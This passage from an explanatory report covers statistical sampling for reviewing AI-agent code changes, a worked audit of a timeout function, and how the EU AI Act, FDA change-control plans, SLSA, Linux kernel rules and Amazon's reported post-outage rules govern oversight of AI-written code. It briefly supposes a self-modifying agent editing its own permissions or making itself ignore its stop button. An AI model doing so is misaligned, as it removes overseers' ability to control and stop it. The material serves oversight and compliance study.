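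`p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n`

If reviewers find no serious faults in 300 changes, the upper bound on the rate of serious faults is 0.99%. At 30,000 changes a day, that rate would still allow about 300 seriously faulty changes a day. Lowering the bound to ten a day would take about 9,000 reviews that find no serious fault, or 1,500 hours at ten minutes each. If reviewers find one serious fault in the 300 changes, the upper bound rises to about 1.6%.

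The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every serious fault. If they notice only a share `q`, the bound becomes roughly `3/(n × q)`. Participants in the experiment by Oertel and colleagues found about two thirds of the faults in unfamiliar code. At that rate, the bound from the clean sample would rise from 300 bad changes a day to about 450. The participants knew that the code contained faults and had only one short method to search, so reviewers of real changes may well find a smaller share. A team can estimate its own `q` by slipping copies of changes with known faults into the sample, as long as nobody can merge them by accident.

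Sampling by risk uses the same hours better. Suppose 1,500 of the 30,000 daily changes touch billing, permissions or the approval rules. A purely random sample of 300 would contain only about 15 of them. The table compares this with a sample that deliberately takes 200, assuming that neither finds a fault:

| | High-risk changes checked | Bad high-risk changes still possible per day | Other changes checked | Bad other changes still possible per day |
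|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 15 | 271 | 285 | 298 |
| Sample by risk | 200 | 22 | 100 | 841 |

With sampling by risk, more trivial faults could go undetected, but far fewer serious ones could. If a high-risk fault takes 200 hours to clean up and any other takes one hour, the worst case falls from about 54,600 hours of cleanup a day to about 5,300. Each bound has 95% confidence on its own, so the confidence that both hold is somewhat lower. The team still needs to check some of the supposedly safe changes at random, because the sorting may be wrong.

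A sample also describes only the process that produced it. When the model, its standing instructions or the reviewer changes, earlier clean results are weak evidence about new code changes, and the count should start again.

### When to audit the whole codebase

Some faults, such as duplicated functions, are hard to see in any single change. To find them, the auditor has to sample functions from the current codebase, including those that nobody has changed recently.

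If 60 randomly chosen functions all pass review, the upper bound on the share that would fail is about 5%, or nearly 1,000 functions in a codebase of 20,000. Reviewing the 60 functions takes 180 hours at three hours each. A team could do this twice a year and use part of the sample for the functions that agents have edited most often since a person last read them. *Between the Commits* (2026), a study of a codebase written entirely by AI, traced each block of code to the commit and trigger that produced it. A team with such a record can find heavily edited functions automatically.

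Full audits are better timed by certain events than by a fixed schedule. One is handing the code to a different model or team, which will have only the written record to work from. Another is a series of changes that each pass review while fixes get slower or break more things. *Measuring What Matters in the Age of AI* suggests tracking how often changes fail, how long regressions take to fix and how much effort review takes. These measures reflect the state of the whole codebase, but they also change when the work itself gets harder.

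Repeating the same task can help show whether the code is becoming harder to change. Every three months, engineers who are new to the code could make the same small addition in a throwaway copy, such as supporting one more search provider. If the typical time rises from 40 minutes to 90, the code has probably become harder to change, because the task is the same. For an agent that modifies itself, the audit should also compare the agent's behaviour with a saved baseline, as Tallam proposes.

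### The report and the verdict

Last, the auditor checks how often the fault in `pick_timeout` affects real searches. The auditor draws 200 searches at random from the agent's log and finds that 12 went to sites where every earlier search had timed out. Eight of those 12 sites respond when given thirty seconds, and the other four seem to be down. The fault therefore affects about 4% of searches, with a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 8%.

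The verdict is to send the function back. The report identifies the exact version and lists four findings in order of importance. Sites that always time out never get more time. The tests don't cover failed searches, uneven response times or the maximum. Lines 19 and 20 would prevent a later change to the maximum from taking effect. The constant 0.37 has no recorded reason. For each finding, the report gives an input or an edit that anyone can use to reproduce the problem.

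It proposes the simplified version with one repair, counting searches that timed out by how long they ran before timing out. Ten timeouts after ten seconds would then produce a limit of 15 seconds, enough for the site that needs 14. The agent can write the repair and the three missing tests. After the agent's last edit, someone else runs the tests and asks a new reader to predict the outputs.

The report also lists what the audit didn't cover. Nobody tested the function with several searches running at once, and nobody knows why the agent chose 1.5 as the multiplier. The approval will apply only to the repaired version and will lapse if someone changes the function, the helper or how the log records a timeout.

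## Who answers for a change: law, standards and project rules

An approval that lapses when somebody changes the code works much like a product's safety certificate. Regulators have long had to decide which changes to a certified product require a new certificate. The European Union's AI Act applies that idea to software that may keep changing after it is sold.

The relevant duties cover "high-risk" AI systems, which include AI inside regulated products and stand-alone systems in fields such as hiring, education, migration and biometrics. Editing its own scaffold doesn't by itself make a coding agent high-risk. The duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published nine days before that date, postponed them. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates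 as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### Oversight while the system runs

*Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, override its output and stop it safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and setting.

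The article does not require a person to read or approve a code change. Its only two-person rule concerns remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but they don't have to review the software that produced it. The law can exempt police and border authorities from this rule.

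A passage in the Act's preamble comes closer to addressing self-modification. As reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, it calls, where appropriate, for built-in limits that the system can't override. An agent that can edit its own permissions would have trouble meeting that description unless its developers kept the permissions out of its reach. Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create duties by themselves.

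### When a change calls for a new assessment

The Act deals with changes through the term "substantial modification". Under the definition on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a change made after a system goes on sale or into service is substantial if it is

`not planned in the first assessment AND (it affects compliance OR it changes the intended purpose)`

A high-risk system that undergoes such a change needs a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that it meets the Act's requirements (European Commission, *Article 43*, fourth paragraph). Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows in marked-up text that the July amendment changed other parts of the article but not this paragraph.

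For an agent that ranks job applicants and can edit its own scaffold, raising the search timeout from ten seconds to thirty almost certainly wouldn't count as substantial. Rewriting the ranking code might, if the new version is less accurate. An edit that made the agent ignore its stop button would count, however small, because the requirements include being able to stop the system. If the agent began to recommend whom to dismiss as well as whom to hire, its purpose would have changed, and the company would need a new assessment even if the code worked perfectly.

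The boundary is less clear for large technical changes that don't alter behaviour. The definition covers a change if compliance "is affected", but the European Commission's *Recital 128* page refers to changes that "may affect" it and gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples. Agents make rewrites easy, so a company that followed the recital closely could have to reassess often.

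For systems that continue to learn in use, the Act exempts changes that the provider, the company responsible for the system, settled in advance and described in the technical documentation. The recital describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which seems broad enough to cover an agent that edits its scaffold. The requirement that the provider determine the changes beforehand is harder to meet. "The agent may set its search timeout anywhere between 5 and 60 seconds" probably meets it. A regulator could reasonably refuse "The agent may make any change that raises its test score", because it specifies how changes are chosen but not what they are. The rules are not yet in force, so nobody has had to decide such a case.

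For every stand-alone category except biometrics, the provider carries out a new assessment itself, without an outside body. It then signs a declaration, which it must keep for ten years. Under Article 47, signing makes the provider responsible for compliance. The Act therefore always makes a company answerable to regulators, but it lets that company decide whether any of its engineers look at the code.

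### Approving a range of changes at once

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a more developed form of the same idea, settling changes in advance. A company that significantly modifies an authorised medical device normally has to make a new submission. McDermott Will & Emery's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices* explains that makers of AI devices can avoid this with a predetermined change control plan, which describes changes before they happen. The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans in December 2024 and issued the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the following August. The law firm Knobbe Martens points out that the guidance isn't legally binding.

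Vecchione writes in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* that a plan describes the intended modifications, explains how the maker will develop, validate and introduce them, and assesses their impact. An invented example shows what each part might contain. A hospital monitor sounds an alarm when a patient's condition becomes dangerous. It catches 95% of emergencies, but 40% of its alarms are false.

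1. **The modifications.** The maker will retrain the monitor on data from more hospitals to reduce false alarms. The patients, the sensors and the purpose stay the same.
2. **The method.** The maker will test each new version on recordings that it never uses for training. A version may go out only if it catches at least 94% of emergencies and gives fewer false alarms than the version in use.
3. **The impact.** Retraining might reduce false alarms overall but miss more emergencies in children, so the maker will also report results for each age group and hold back any version that does worse for one of them.

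A version that catches 96% of emergencies with 30% false alarms can go to hospitals without a new submission, but a version that predicts emergencies an hour ahead needs one, even if it would save more lives, because the plan doesn't cover prediction.

This is a middle way between approving each change and approving none. People decide once about a whole class of changes, and each change must then pass a test they agreed to before seeing any results. Meta similarly approves a program once for all the mechanical edits it makes.

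If the plan let each version catch one percentage point fewer emergencies than the version before it, ten updates could bring the monitor from 95% down to 85% without breaking a rule. A fixed floor of 94% prevents that. It is harder to stop a version from passing by luck. If the test recordings contain 400 emergencies, a version whose true rate is only 93% has about a one-in-four chance of reaching 94%. A maker that keeps trying new versions will probably get a poor one through, so a plan should limit the number of attempts or require fresh recordings.

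Retraining suits such a plan because a few numbers capture most of what matters about the result. A coding agent's edits to itself vary much more. A developer could write a plan for changes to the agent's timeouts or the wording of its search queries, but would struggle to write one for "improvements to the scaffold" that excluded any change.

### The two-person rule for source code

Software supply-chain standards, by contrast, cover every change. SLSA grades source-code control on four levels. The first requires only version control, while the fourth requires two "trusted persons" to agree to each change to a protected branch, such as the main codebase. SLSA defines a trusted person as a human whom the organisation has authorised, so an AI agent can't be one of the two.

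If an engineer submits a change, one other trusted person has to review it, but if an agent submits it under its own identity, two people have to. A team could avoid one of those two reviews by having an engineer submit the agent's work, and the engineer would then count as one of the two people under the standard even if they had barely looked at it. The Claude Code team aims to involve at most one person in most changes, which would not meet this level unless the team grants Claude an exception.

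SLSA allows an exception for a "trusted robot", which may merge changes without two people's review. Its examples are programs that move code between repositories and Dependabot, which updates the outside software that a project uses. But SLSA requires that nobody be able to influence a trusted robot's own code unilaterally. An agent that can merge edits to its own scaffold fails that condition. An agent could qualify, and so change other software without two people's review, if its scaffold changed only with two people's agreement.

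Approval also applies only to the final version. If an agent fixes a failing check after two people have approved its change, they have to review the fix as well. This covers follow-up edits, which usually go unreviewed, but it takes more of the reviewers' time. The standard recommends that reviews cover at least the security-relevant properties of the code. It requires the review software to show the changes clearly, but it can't ensure that reviewers read them.

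### Signing off code for the Linux kernel

Every contributor to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, adds a "Signed-off-by" line with their name to certify that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence. The kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents from adding this line, because only humans can legally make the certification. The person who submits the code must review all of the AI-generated parts, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility for the contribution.

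The Linux kernel's policy is the most explicit about reading code of the rules compared here. It is hard to enforce, since a sign-off doesn't prove that anyone read the code. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) traces the policy to a 2025 meeting of kernel maintainers, where Sasha Levin promised to write it down but didn't commit to enforcing it. StrongDM has almost the opposite rule, that people must not review code.

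The kernel documentation now also includes instructions for AI assistants on handling bugs. An assistant should try to reproduce any bug that isn't trivial, write a fix, check that it works and say what it couldn't test. A person must send the report. The stated reason is that maintainers waste too much time on unverified reports and untested fixes.

Kernel developers agree much less about labelling. The February 2026 version of the Linux kernel documentation asked contributors to name the AI tool and model in an "Assisted-by" line. In July, Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* asked colleagues about a proposal to write just "LLM" there, because naming the product gave its maker free advertising. The proposal did not change the sign-off rule. Corbet noted that at least one maintainer was already removing the labels before accepting changes. Another developer wanted to drop the requirement,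 calling the resulting data flawed and its purpose unclear. In the thread on *Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution* (2026), Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains parts of the kernel, objected that the label was already useful for many changes there.

### Amazon after its outages

In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that AI-assisted changes had contributed to a run of outages at Amazon's online shop. According to *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026), the newspaper also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer's approval for such changes. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, which had given an engineer bad advice based on an outdated internal wiki, and that none involved AI-written code. It also denied reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools.

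Internal documents complicate the denial. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that a document for a company meeting first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in the incidents, and that the reference disappeared before the meeting. NDTV, relaying Business Insider, describes temporary 90-day rules for about 335 systems that directly affect customers. Engineers had to have two people review each change and had to record it in an approval tool.

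Both accounts could be largely true. As reported, the two-reviewer rule depends on which system an engineer changes, not on whether AI helped, so Amazon could have tightened approval without a special rule for AI. The worst outage also had less to do with AI than the headlines suggested. NDTV reports that Amazon lost 120,000 orders in one incident in which its AI assistant played a part. Three days later, it lost 6.3 million because of a change that skipped the formal approval process. A stricter rule would have helped in the second incident only if the deployment tools had enforced it.

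Amazon has confirmed one new requirement, mandatory peer review for access to production, the live systems that customers use. The Stack noted that Amazon didn't say who counts as a peer. Amazon introduced the requirement after a December 2025 interruption to a tool that shows cloud customers their costs. A senior employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let an AI agent resolve a problem without intervening. Amazon blamed the interruption on misconfigured permissions and said the same thing could have happened with any tool.

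### What each rule demands

| Rule | Must a person read the change? | Must a person approve it? | Limit agreed in advance? | Who answers for it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | No | No, but a substantial modification needs a new assessment | Yes, for exempt changes | The provider |
| FDA change control plan | No | Not if it fits the plan | Yes | The device maker |
| SLSA, Level 4 | Two people must review it | Yes, two people | No | Not specified |
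| Linux kernel | Yes, the AI-generated parts | Yes, the submitter signs off | No | The submitter |
| Amazon's 90-day rules, as reported | Two people must review it | Yes | No | Not reported |

SLSA and the kernel's rule apply to code that someone submits to a repository, so they don't cover notes that an agent saves to its memory. The AI Act could cover them, because its test is how a change affects the system's compliance or purpose, whichever layer the change is in. If the hiring agent stored a note that led it to reject more applicants over fifty, the note might be a substantial modification. The provider would first have to notice the change, most likely by comparing the agent's decisions with those of the version it originally assessed.
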